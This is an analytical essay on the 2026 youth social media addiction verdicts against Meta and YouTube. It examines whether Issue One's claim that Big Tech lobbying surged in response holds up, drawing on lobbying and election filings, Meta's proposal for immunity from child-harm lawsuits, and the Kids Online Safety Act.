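For decades, Section 230 had kept most cases about harm on social media from reaching a jury. The law says an online service shall not be treated as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts. Courts therefore look at the source of the duty the company allegedly broke. Section 230 blocks a parent's claim that YouTube failed to remove a dangerous video, because that duty is a publisher's. But if the parent sues because autoplay kept a child awake every night, the duty is arguably one that applies to any company that designs a product.

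Both sets of lawyers used this distinction. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher". Instead, the state accused Meta of making deceptive statements and designing harmful products. The deception claim was safer because an executive's assurance about safety is the company's own speech, not a user's post.

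K.G.M.'s lawyers based their case on the apps' design and lack of warnings. Courthouse News reported that the makers of all the apps asked for judgment before trial, arguing that any harm came from the content and not from the apps. Meta said that endless scrolling, for example, had merely led K.G.M. to watch other people's posts.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected that argument in November 2025. She wrote that a feature could cause harm of its own even if it also led a user to harmful content. K.G.M. had testified that endless scrolling harmed her, and Kuhl held that this was enough for a jury to consider. On the failure to warn, Meta said a warning would have changed nothing because K.G.M. had never read Instagram's terms of service. Kuhl pointed out that K.G.M. wanted large, prominent warnings, not text hidden in the terms. K.G.M.'s mother had testified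 that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers.

Meta also invoked the First Amendment, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about platforms' right to choose what they show. Meta argued that arranging other people's posts is a form of expression, like editing a newspaper, and that K.G.M.'s claims would force it to arrange them differently. Kuhl answered that features such as endless scrolling are unlike an editor's choices because they affect users "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". At trial, the court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

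The argument's weak point is that design and content are hard to separate, since an endless feed with nothing in it would harm nobody. Some features are much closer to publishing than others. A recommendation algorithm chooses which posts a user sees, while a late-night notification interrupts sleep whatever the post says. Kuhl herself ruled in 2024 that some features could not serve as a basis for liability. In a suit by a group of states against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) allowed much of the states' consumer protection case to proceed but called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation".

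New Mexico's case also rested partly on recommendations. In explaining in August why Section 230 did not protect Meta, Biedscheid said he had found no binding precedent on similar facts. He relied on decisions from elsewhere, including a 2021 federal appeals court ruling that Snap could be sued over a filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous behavior. Higher courts could therefore disagree. Meta said Kaley's lawyers were trying to "improperly circumvent Section 230 and the First Amendment" and predicted a reversal on appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, also thought the companies had some strong grounds, saying in the ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) that the verdicts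 "might be reduced or wiped away entirely".

The Section 230 defense failed before trial. Kuhl first let claims about endless scrolling proceed in October 2023, and Biedscheid refused to dismiss New Mexico's case in May 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Fails to Escape New Mexico AG’s Child Sex Abuse Lawsuit* (2024) reported. The companies had therefore known for years that these cases might reach juries, and they could have begun lobbying in response long before March 2026.

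### The dispute over causation

The companies' other main defense in Los Angeles was that social media had not caused Kaley's problems. Their lawyers pointed to medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at home. Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its feed of short vertical videos. But that figure leaves out the rest of YouTube, and Shorts launched in 2020, years after she started using the site.

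The legal standard weakened these defenses. Kaley had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing her illness, not that the apps were the sole or main cause. A jury could therefore believe everything Meta said about her home life and still find Meta liable.

The companies also argued that science has not shown that social media causes mental illness in general. Ortutay and Huamani (2026) report in *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* that Zuckerberg told the jury he still held this view. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not list social media addiction, and some researchers doubt that "addiction" is the right word for heavy use.

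Meta made a similar case in New Mexico. Its experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, testified that existing studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid later found their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had weighed all the evidence together. Neither verdict settles the scientific question. The Los Angeles jury decided what had probably happened to one person, and its verdict provides little evidence of how often this happens to others.

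### Why small awards mattered

At its 2025 pace, Meta takes in $375 million of revenue in about 16 hours and $4.2 million in about 11 minutes. Lanier had tried to convey this scale with a jar of M&Ms, each standing for $1 billion of the companies' worth. He admitted afterward he had expected a larger award.

But K.G.M.'s lawsuit was a bellwether, a case tried early to show both sides how similar cases may go. Kuhl had picked three bellwethers from the many cases before her to help the parties settle the rest. More than 2,400 similar lawsuits were pending before a single federal judge in California, and thousands more were pending in the state's own courts. If each of the 2,400 federal cases ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $14.4 billion. That figure is only an illustration, since the facts vary and many plaintiffs would lose or settle for less, but it shows why the companies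 could not treat the verdict as minor.

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the ABA Journal that two or three more such verdicts in Los Angeles would probably prompt settlements. Lawyers and journalists compared the litigation with the lawsuits that forced tobacco companies to stop marketing to minors in the 1990s. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) said the $6 million would barely affect the companies' finances, but the wider damage could be much greater.

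New Mexico's verdict raised a similar prospect for government claims. The state has only 2.1 million residents, and more than 40 state attorneys general had sued Meta. The $375 million penalty alone was about 14 times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

### How investors reacted

Meta's shares rose 5 percent in after-hours trading on 24 March, after the New Mexico verdict. The Associated Press took the rise as a sign that shareholders were unconcerned.

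Meta's shares fell to a 10-month low on 26 March, the day after the Los Angeles verdict, as Varghese reported in *Meta shares slip after US jury verdicts raise concerns* (2026). They closed 8 percent lower, according to Morningstar's *Meta*. Alphabet and Snap also fell. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Shares Drop On Fears US Verdicts Open Door To Deluge* reported losses of 2.8 percent for Alphabet and 12.5 percent for Snap at one point in the day, while Varghese reported 2.2 percent and about 6 percent.

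The verdicts were only part of the reason Meta's stock fell 11 percent that week. Adam Sarhan, who runs the investment firm 50 Park Investments, called them a catalyst for selling "rather than the sole cause", since investors were already worried about Meta's spending on AI and competition from TikTok. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $280 Billion Tailspin Sparks ‘Tobacco Moment’ Questions* (2026) also attributed the fall to both legal risk and AI spending.

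Morningstar's analysts thought the market had overreacted and did not change their estimate of Meta's value. They called the penalties negligible and said investors feared more lawsuits and laws that would force changes to the apps. They added that a single national standard might help Meta, because smaller competitors would find it harder to comply. If they were right, decisions in Congress could affect Meta more than either verdict that week.

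### Which of the eleven organizations were defendants

Most of the organizations in Issue One's lobbying count had no part in either lawsuit, although its headline describes "Big Tech" as reeling from the verdicts.

| Organization | New Mexico | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Found liable | Found liable |
| Alphabet (Google and YouTube) | Not a defendant | Found liable |
| Snap | Not a defendant | Settled before trial |
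| ByteDance (TikTok) | Not a defendant | Settled before trial |
| Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, X | Not defendants | Not defendants |
| TechNet, NetChoice | Not defendants | Not defendants |

Two of the seven outsiders had a loose connection to the litigation. New Mexico's representative said X was one of the companies that had contributed to harm in the state, and NetChoice was a party to the Supreme Court case that Meta cited in its free speech defense. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had less reason than Meta to change their lobbying within days of the verdicts, though they might worry that lawyers would one day make similar claims about AI products.

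The four defendants spent about $52 million on lobbying in 2025, most of the total but only about 3 percent more than in 2024. If the court losses drove up lobbying in 2026, the increase should be largest at these four companies, especially Meta.

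## The April 2026 report and what its figures show

Issue One published its report on 21 April 2026, four weeks after the New Mexico verdict. The first-quarter filings gave the first evidence of whether the four companies sued in Los Angeles, especially Meta, were lobbying more heavily. Issue One described a surge across the industry.

### What Issue One claimed

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) put federal lobbying spending by the eleven organizations at $20 million from January to March, or about $226,000 a day. It counted 307 lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress. It said "major tech titans" had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections.

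The report tied this money to the trials, describing a "lobbying blitz" and a campaign of "damage control" meant to kill safeguards and rewrite laws in Washington and the states. Alix Fraser, Issue One's vice president of advocacy, said that instead of changing course the industry had "opened the floodgates". Issue One's press release, *New report details how Big Tech injects huge sums into its influence* (2026), leaves the lawsuits out of its headline but repeats the claim in its text.

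The 307 lobbyists that Issue One wrote the six companies "hired" during the quarter include people who already worked for them, and 30 belong to outside firms that represent two or more of the six. Meta had 86 lobbyists, only one more than Minkin counted a year earlier in *Big Tech Lobbies for a Seat at the Table* (2025).

### Rebuilding the total for early 2025

Issue One compared each organization's spending with the first quarter of 2025 but gave no combined total for that quarter. The table includes that total so that readers can tell whether $20 million was a surge.

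| Organization | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $8.0 million | $7.08 million | −11% |
| Alphabet | $3.8 million | $4.13 million | +9% |
| Microsoft | $2.4 million | $2.6 million | +8% |
| ByteDance | $2.83 million | $1.6 million | about −45% |
| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.56 million | +333% |
| Nvidia | $0.95 million (estimate) | $1.3 million | +37% |
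| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1.02 million | +82% |
| Snap | $0.3 million (estimate) | $0.40 million | Modest rise |
| TechNet | $0.57 million | $0.37 million | −35% |
| X | $0.17 million | $0.19 million | +12% |
| NetChoice | $0.11 million | $0.06 million | −45% |
| Total | $20.1 million | $20.3 million | +1% |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Minkin and from Issue One's April report, and Microsoft's comes from Axios (2025). The figures for Nvidia and Snap are estimates. Issue One said Nvidia's spending had risen 37 percent to $1.3 million, so it must have been about $950,000 before. Subtracting the other five companies' spending from Minkin's six-company total of just over $17.5 million leaves about $300,000 for Snap.

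The combined total barely changed from a year earlier. Seven organizations spent about $2.7 million more and four spent about $2.4 million less, a net increase of about $300,000. Because several of the figures are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from near zero to nearly $500,000. Issue One called the spending a "lobbying blitz" in both years.

The eleven companies' average daily spending also changed little, from about $223,000 in early 2025 to $226,000 in early 2026. Issue One's January report had given a much higher daily figure for 2025, nearly $330,000, but it covered eight companies and divided their spending by only the days Congress was in session.

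The table also shows that the 11 organizations Issue One counted were nine companies and two trade associations. Issue One attributed the $20 million to 11 companies and their trade associations, but the nine companies and two associations in the report already add up to $20.3 million, or $226,000 a day over 90 days, which leaves nothing for two more companies.

### Checking the filings

The sums for Meta and Anthropic match their filings. Quiver Quantitative (2026), a financial data site that republishes lobbying disclosures, lists $7,080,000 for Meta. Anthropic (2026) reported $1,560,000 in its own filing.

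Alphabet's figure is harder to check. A separate Quiver Quantitative (2026) page lists $2,860,000 for Google Client Services, the subsidiary that files Google's main report, which is $1.27 million less than Issue One's figure for Alphabet. Issue One's broader count is better if the extra reports come from other subsidiaries, as Munis suggests. If they come from outside lobbying firms, it counts those firms' fees twice, because Google's own total already includes them.

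Whether the industry total rose or fell depends on which Google figure is used. Google's main filing was about $3 million in early 2025, according to Axios, so it fell slightly, while Issue One's figure for Alphabet rose. With the main filing in place of Issue One's figure, the eleven organizations' total falls from about $19.3 million to $19.0 million. Adding Amazon, which Issue One left out, makes little difference because its spending rose only from $4.3 million to $4.4 million.

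### Eight days out of ninety

The first verdict came on 24 March, a week before the quarter ended, so at most eight of the quarter's 90 days could reflect any reaction to the court losses.

At the average daily rate, the eleven organizations would have spent about $1.8 million in those eight days. If all of them had doubled their lobbying on the day of the first verdict, the quarter's spending would have risen by only about 9 percent. Meta's share of that increase would have been about $600,000, less than the $900,000 by which its total fell.

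An increase that fast is also unlikely, because much of the cost of lobbying is salaries and retainers, which a company can't raise much in a week. Meta's filing gives only one total for the quarter, so Meta could have cut its lobbying in January and February and then increased it in the last week of March, but the filing contains no evidence that it did.

Meta spent $7.08 million in the first quarter of 2026, less than in the first quarter of either 2024 or 2025. A defender of the report could object that early 2025 is an unfair baseline, because Meta was then preparing to fight the Federal Trade Commission in an antitrust trial and its $8 million was its highest quarterly total up to that point. But Minkin reported that the $8 million was only about 5 percent more than Meta had spent in the first quarter of 2024, which puts the 2024 figure at roughly $7.6 million.

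### Which companies spent more

The defendants' combined lobbying fell, while spending roughly doubled at three AI companies that had no part in either trial.

| Group | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Alphabet, ByteDance, Snap (defendants) | $14.9 million | $13.2 million | −12% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia | $1.9 million | $3.9 million | +107% |
| Microsoft, X, TechNet, NetChoice | $3.3 million | $3.2 million | −1% |

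ByteDance accounts for most of the decline in the defendants' spending, and it had a separate reason to spend less. In January 2026 it completed a deal that gave investors including Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake majority ownership of TikTok's US business, which ended the threat of a ban. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) notes that the new US company files separately from ByteDance. Some of TikTok's lobbying may therefore now appear in the new company's filings. The other three defendants' combined spending also fell, by about 4 percent from a year earlier.

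Anthropic's spending rose by $1.2 million, more than that of any other organization on the list. The company spent the quarter in a dispute with the Pentagon over which uses of its models it would allow in classified settings. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) links the company's record spending to this dispute. Anthropic's filing supports the link, since its subjects include defense procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". Three of the seven lobbyists in the filing were new.

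Anthropic's filing mentions the KIDS Act (a House bill on children's online safety) and the wellbeing of AI users, but these are two entries in a long list that runs from export controls to the census. Anthropic's spending also began growing well before the trials. According to Legilist, it rose from $100,000 a quarter in early 2024 to $250,000 at the end of that year and $920,000 in the second quarter of 2025. The steepest rise came in the spring of 2025, when spending more than doubled from the previous quarter.

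OpenAI's $1.02 million was also a record for the company. Axios reported that OpenAI's filing covers copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Nvidia lobbied on export controls. Axios described Nvidia's spending as steady, while Issue One reported a 37 percent rise. Both can be right, because Nvidia's $1.3 million was well above its spending in early 2025 but close to its 2025 average of $1.24 million a quarter.

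Percentages make the AI companies' growth look larger than it was in dollars. Anthropic's 333 percent increase came to $1.2 million, while Meta's 11 percent decrease came to $0.9 million. Rounding also changes the percentage noticeably when the starting figure is so small. Axios gives Anthropic's growth as 344 percent because it uses $1.6 million instead of $1.56 million.

Lobbying also grew far beyond the companies on Issue One's list. Outside lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter, up 36 percent from a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg Law article reposted by Mehlman Consulting (2026), itself a lobbying firm. More than 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time, amid disputes over data centers, copyright and AI safety. For the last quarter of 2025, Bloomberg Government had reported growth of 38 percent, to what it called a record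 $37.2 million. The two totals can't have the same scope, because a 36 percent rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the reported record. Still, the similar growth rates suggest that AI lobbying was growing about as fast before the verdicts as in the quarter that included them.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, more than tripled its quarterly lobbying, from $123,000 to $420,000. The many community fights over new data centers are enough to explain that increase, even without the child-safety verdicts.

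### Where the $190 million came from

The $190 million election figure is more than nine times the lobbying figure, so Issue One's argument depends heavily on it. The April report doesn't break it down, but in *Paying for Power*, Adu (2026), a policy intern at Issue One, lists more than $125 million for Leading the Future and more than $65 million for Meta. These amounts add up to $190 million, so they are almost certainly the two parts of the election figure.

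The table divides them further, using election filings and news reports.

| Committee or network | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future super PAC | $50.3 million | Received by 31 December 2025 |
| Think Big and American Mission, from other donors | $0.75 million | Received by 31 December 2025 |
| Rest of the Leading the Future network's announced total | about $74 million | Announced as raised in the second half of 2025 |
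| American Technology Excellence Project (Meta) | $45 million | Reported by February 2026 |
| Meta's other committees | about $20 million | Reported by February 2026 |
| Total | about $190 million | |

All of this money predates the verdicts, so it cannot have been a response to them. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future had announced its $125 million by the time it filed its year-end report. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) appeared on 2 February, seven weeks before the New Mexico verdict.

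Meta's share is the less certain of the two. According to AllSides, the $65 million was for the American Technology Excellence Project and Meta's California committee. Later that month, Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported $65 million for two newer committees, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow, on top of an earlier $45 million. If Axios is right, Meta had committed at least $110 million, and Issue One's total is too low.

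The smaller figure is more likely to be correct. Meta is unlikely to have put the same sum into two different pairs of committees within a month, and Adu treats $65 million as the total for all four. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* page lists only $2.8 million in contributions to that Meta-linked committee. The newer committees probably drew on money Meta had already set aside.

Issue One also oversimplifies in describing the $190 million as money put into super PACs, because more than half of Leading the Future's $125 million had not appeared in super PAC filings by the end of 2025. The figure was also too low in one respect, since the network's announced total had passed $140 million five days before Issue One published its report. According to Axios, all the new money that the network's super PAC received between January and March came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.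 Some of it could have arrived after the verdicts, but neither the firm nor its founders were defendants.

Meta is the only one of the eleven organizations known to have contributed company money to the $190 million election total, and it gave about a third of it. Leading the Future's named donors are individuals, such as OpenAI's president, and firms outside Issue One's list. Issue One's lobbying and election figures therefore cover largely different spenders. The lobbying figure includes Anthropic, but the election figure does not seem to include its $20 million gift to Public First Action, since the total reaches $190 million without it.

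That omission matters because Fraser said the industry was funding super PACs "to defeat any candidate who opposes their agenda", but the companies on Issue One's list had no single agenda. By April, a super PAC tied to the Anthropic-funded group had spent nearly $470,000 supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, while Leading the Future was trying to defeat him.

### The case for Issue One's reading

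Issue One's argument is stronger than its headline suggests. The companies could tell they were in trouble before any verdict, because judges in both states had let the claims go forward years earlier. A company that expects to lose can seek political protection early, so money raised in late 2025 could be part of the same defense even though it came before the verdicts.

This argument best fits Meta's committees, which listed "putting parents in charge" among their aims, and poorly fits Leading the Future, whose known donors had little at stake in the trials. It also makes Meta's lobbying harder to explain, because Meta was the company most exposed to the verdicts, yet it cut its lobbying spending in the quarter when both juries were hearing evidence. The argument also differs from the headline, which describes the industry as "reeling" from losses it has already suffered rather than preparing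 for one.

The subjects of the lobbying support Issue One's argument more strongly than the amount spent. Meta's filing for early 2026 lists the Kids Online Safety Act, Section 230 and about 20 bills on children's online safety, including the App Store Accountability Act, the Stop the Scroll Act and the KIDS Act. Google also lobbied on children's online safety, according to Axios. A company can move its lobbyists from tax policy to child safety without spending more, so a flat total does not rule out a change in priorities.

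But Meta was already lobbying on both Section 230 and children's online protection in the first quarter of 2025. The 2026 list of bills may be longer only because members of Congress had introduced more of them. Without a breakdown by subject, nobody can tell whether child safety took up a larger share of Meta's lobbying.

Federal lobbying reports also leave out much of what the companies do elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's filing uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definition of lobbying, so the reported $1.56 million excludes anything the company spent on the rival AI bills in Illinois. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California state politics in 2025, compared with $34 million for oil and gas, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026).

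The same newsletter gives the best example of spending that did follow the verdicts. California Leads, a super PAC backed by the technology industry, spent $2.4 million on state legislative races in four days in April. The Tech Oversight Project said the PAC was targeting lawmakers who might support protections for children, stronger privacy or charges for data centers. But California's primary was less than two months away, and a committee trying to influence it would have had to spend in the spring even without the verdicts.

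Finally, a reaction to the March verdicts would normally show up in the next quarter's filings, which Issue One did not yet have in April. According to its later report, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), the eleven spent about 10 percent more in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and nearly all of that increase came after March.

### How the claim spread

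Munis' article in *Fortune*, published two days after the report, led with the report's figure of $226,000 a day but did not mention the verdicts. Instead, it linked the lobbying to AI regulation and public unease about data centers, citing a Pew survey in which about a third of Americans said the centers did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local life.

Michael Beckel, who directs Issue One's work on money in politics, was also more careful in *Fortune* than the report had been. He said lobbying was one way companies "try to buy access and influence in Washington" and called lobbying and campaign money a "one-two punch". Neither remark depends on what the juries decided. Munis did write that the companies were "spending more than ever on lobbying", which is true of Anthropic and OpenAI but not of Meta, whose spending fell, according to the same article.

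Advocacy groups still linked the lobbying to the trials. Adu described it as a surge and wrote that the industry was in "full damage-control mode." The Tech Oversight Project presented the figures alongside an account of more than 70 families who had come to the Capitol, some directly from the two trials, to talk about children harmed by social media or AI. It contrasted the families' single day of meetings with the regular access of more than 300 lobbyists. Like *Fortune*, it attributed the $20 million to eleven companies, but its own list includes only nine, which together spent $19.9 million.

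Neither Issue One's report nor the *Fortune* article includes a response from any of the companies. Raw Story reported that the eight companies covered in Issue One's analysis of 2025 lobbying declined to comment or did not respond when it was published. Leading the Future's leaders did respond that April after advocacy groups urged Democrats to refuse its support. They told Axios that they would back candidates who favored a national AI framework that "creates American jobs and protects the safety of users, families, and communities".

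## What the companies sought in Washington after the verdicts

The companies' requests to Congress and the White House after March 2026 are better evidence of a reaction to the verdicts than their total spending, because priorities can change while spending stays flat. In July, Issue One alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had won a seat on a White House advisory council hours after the verdicts, and that the White House had then spared him and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, from a Senate hearing. It also alleged that Meta had tried to add legal immunity to the Kids Online Safety Act.

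### Child safety and other subjects in the filings

According to lobbying reports for early 2026, Meta and Google lobbied on children's online safety, while OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic lobbied mostly on subjects neither jury had considered, such as copyright, chip exports and defense procurement.

This division continued later in the year. Online child safety was still among Meta's priorities in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). Gold reported that AI companies lobbied on antitrust law in the third quarter. They had a new reason to care about it by September, when customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of violating antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI development.

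Some bills fall into both groups. The House's main child-safety bill covers AI chatbots as well as social media, so Anthropic or OpenAI could lobby on it to protect a chatbot business that neither verdict had affected.

### Zuckerberg's seat on the advisory council

The body that Issue One called the "Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council" is named the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and its remit is wider than AI. According to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), it advises the president on how to strengthen American leadership in science and technology. It can recommend policies but not enact them.

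Issue One wrote that the appointment came "just hours after juries in California and New Mexico" found Meta negligent. But the White House posted *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) at 9:13 a.m. Washington time on 25 March, the day after the New Mexico verdict and before the Los Angeles jury found against Meta later that day. The New Mexico jury found violations of consumer protection law, not negligence.

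Trump had probably picked Zuckerberg as an adviser before either verdict, since presidents rarely choose advisers overnight. The White House went ahead with the appointment the morning after a jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta, which suggests that the verdict did little damage to Zuckerberg's standing there. But the appointment is poor evidence that Meta sought protection because it had lost. The other advisers Issue One named were Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen, and none of them ran a company that had lost either trial.

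A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Zuckerberg in the Capitol the next day, 26 March, after a meeting in the office of John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. Thune decides which bills reach the Senate floor and supported the Kids Online Safety Act, so he was an obvious person for Meta to see after the Los Angeles verdict. But the date alone doesn't establish what the meeting was about or when the two offices arranged it.

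Meta's good relations with the White House owed much to Dina Powell McCormick, its president and vice chairman. She helped Zuckerberg win Trump's favor, according to The Wall Street Journal's *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* (2026). But by December the company faced a Congress wary of AI, and the White House had become more cautious about appearing with technology executives. Three days after the midterm elections, the White House canceled a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*).

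### The Senate hearing

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, invited four chief executives to testify on 23 June: Zuckerberg, Pichai, Shou Zi Chew of TikTok and Evan Spiegel of Snap. All four companies had been defendants in the Los Angeles case. According to Newsday, the hearing's title ended with the question "Is This Social Media's Big Tobacco Moment?" Lawyers and journalists had made the same comparison after the verdicts, so the trials probably helped put the subject on Grassley's agenda.

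The White House then helped Zuckerberg and Pichai avoid the hearing, Politico reported, citing five sources. According to the Washington Examiner's summary, *Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai reportedly spared from tough Senate hearing*, Grassley agreed to hear from lower-level executives, and in return the administration would back his package of bills against online child exploitation and "sextortion", blackmail that uses sexual images.

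Issue One's allegation is therefore well supported, though by unnamed sources. Issue One omits what Grassley received in return. It says the intervention shielded the two men from public scrutiny but doesn't mention that their companies would still send witnesses. It also dates the hearing to July, perhaps because the committee had postponed it. Meta declined to comment on the invitations.

Issue One went further, saying that access had "bought protection". The reported bargain was between a senator and the White House, and its terms did not involve company money. Meta's political spending may have made the White House more willing to help, but so may Zuckerberg's personal relationship with Trump, and the reported terms don't show whether either did.

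### Meta's immunity proposal

On 18 June, twelve weeks after the Los Angeles verdict, Reuters reported that Meta was lobbying Congress for immunity from child-harm claims. The report, *Meta lobbies Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits* (Godoy, 2026), relied on one unnamed source and on proposed legislative text that Reuters had reviewed. The source said Meta had offered to stop opposing the Kids Online Safety Act if Congress added the text to it.

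The text would have made online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" on all claims for loss related to the safety or privacy of people under 18 online, according to Fox Business' *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children*. Accompanying language would have overridden state laws on children's online safety and privacy.

The words "under state law" would have covered negligence lawsuits in federal court too, because negligence is a matter of state law even when a federal judge hears the case. The table shows how the wording would probably have applied to each kind of case.

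| Type of case | Legal basis | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M.'s case and similar ones in California courts | State law on negligence | Blocked |
| Families' and school districts' cases in federal court | Mostly state law | Mostly blocked |
| New Mexico's case against Meta | State consumer protection and public nuisance law | Probably blocked, though the state could argue that a penalty is not a claim for "loss" |
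| Claims under federal children's privacy law | Federal law | Not blocked by this wording |

Trial lawyers and Meta disagreed about whether the provision would end lawsuits already filed. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, said it would end any lawsuit still pending when the law took effect. She told Reuters that there was "no other way to read this language". Meta at first declined to comment, but its spokesperson Stephanie Otway later said the provision "does not extinguish existing lawsuits, nor does it represent blanket immunity." Otway said it would set uniform national standards in place of "plaintiffs' lawyers or patchwork state legislation".

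Duncan's reading fits the published sentence better, because it covers "all claims" with no exception for existing ones. Meta could reply that courts usually presume a new law does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. When Congress protected gun makers from many lawsuits in 2005, it expressly told courts to dismiss pending cases. Without a similar instruction, judges would have had to decide whether thousands of families could continue their lawsuits. Even on Meta's reading, the proposal would have protected companies from most future claims.

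Issue One called the proposal "total legal immunity" aimed at thousands of state and federal lawsuits. The text would have come close to that, but claims based on federal law could still have gone ahead.

Marsha Blackburn, the bill's Republican sponsor, rejected the idea. "We have not seen that proposed language and would never consider it," her spokesperson told Reuters. In August the Senate Commerce Committee approved Blackburn's version of the bill. Reports of the vote describe new duties for platforms but mention no immunity from lawsuits.

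This proposal matches the verdicts more closely than anything else the companies sought in 2026. It would have barred the kind of claim that succeeded against Meta in both states. Meta had previously called for federal rules to replace state laws on children's online safety, but immunity from lawsuits goes well beyond that. Meta may have drafted the proposal before the verdicts, since Reuters did not report when the company first circulated the text, and it had faced these lawsuits for years. The request would not have noticeably raised Meta's lobbying total, because lobbyists already working on a bill can ask for one more sentence at almost no extra cost.

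### The Kids Online Safety Act in 2026

Meta helped derail the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 and opposed it again after its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. According to Axios, the company dropped its opposition in 2026 as part of a deal that would have blocked state AI laws and required Apple's and Google's app stores to verify ages. Reuters instead reported that Meta wanted immunity from lawsuits in return. Both accounts may be right, because the same senators were negotiating all of these issues at once.

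Josh Golin of Fairplay, a group that campaigns for children's online safety, was unimpressed by Meta's change of position and told Axios that the company would accept a duty of care as long as it got its "pound of flesh in return".

The main difference between the House and Senate bills was the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The House Energy and Commerce Committee dropped it from its version in March, The Washington Times (2026) reported. That version became part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined 12 bills.

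| | House KIDS Act | Senate Kids Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | "Reasonable policies" to address certain harms | Duty of care |
| Harms covered | Include threats of violence, sexual exploitation and sales of drugs and alcohol | Include eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use |
| Other requirements | Parental controls, including for games, messaging and AI chatbots | Protective default settings for minors and a system for reporting harm |
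| Progress | Passed the House on 29 June | Approved by committee on 5 August |

The harms addressed in the Senate bill are much closer to those in the Los Angeles case than the harms addressed in the House bill are. K.G.M. had sued over depression, body dysmorphia and features that kept her on the apps. The House bill concentrates on dangers such as predators and drug dealers.

The House passed its bill by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The House used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill had 11 votes to spare. Shortly before the vote, Republican and Democratic leaders of the committee had agreed to let states keep or pass stricter laws. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat involved, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could still impose their own duty of care. This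 compromise went against Meta, which wanted one national standard to replace state rules.

Critics objected to the House bill for opposing reasons. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said it would shield social media companies in court at a time when families were suing them over the design of their products. Free speech groups thought the bill went too far. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the First Amendment does not let the government redesign the places people use for speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would have to collect more information about everyone's age to avoid liability for treating a teenager as an adult.

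David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposed the Senate bill, calling it "a dangerous assault on free speech" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). He argued that government could use the bill's duty of care to treat lawful content as dangerous to minors. Meta's commercial interest in weakening the bill therefore overlapped with objections from groups that would have raised them regardless of the company's spending.

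The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous and that Blackburn counted 75 senators behind the bill, more than the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Blackburn told colleagues that Congress would pass it "in spite of all the money that they have."

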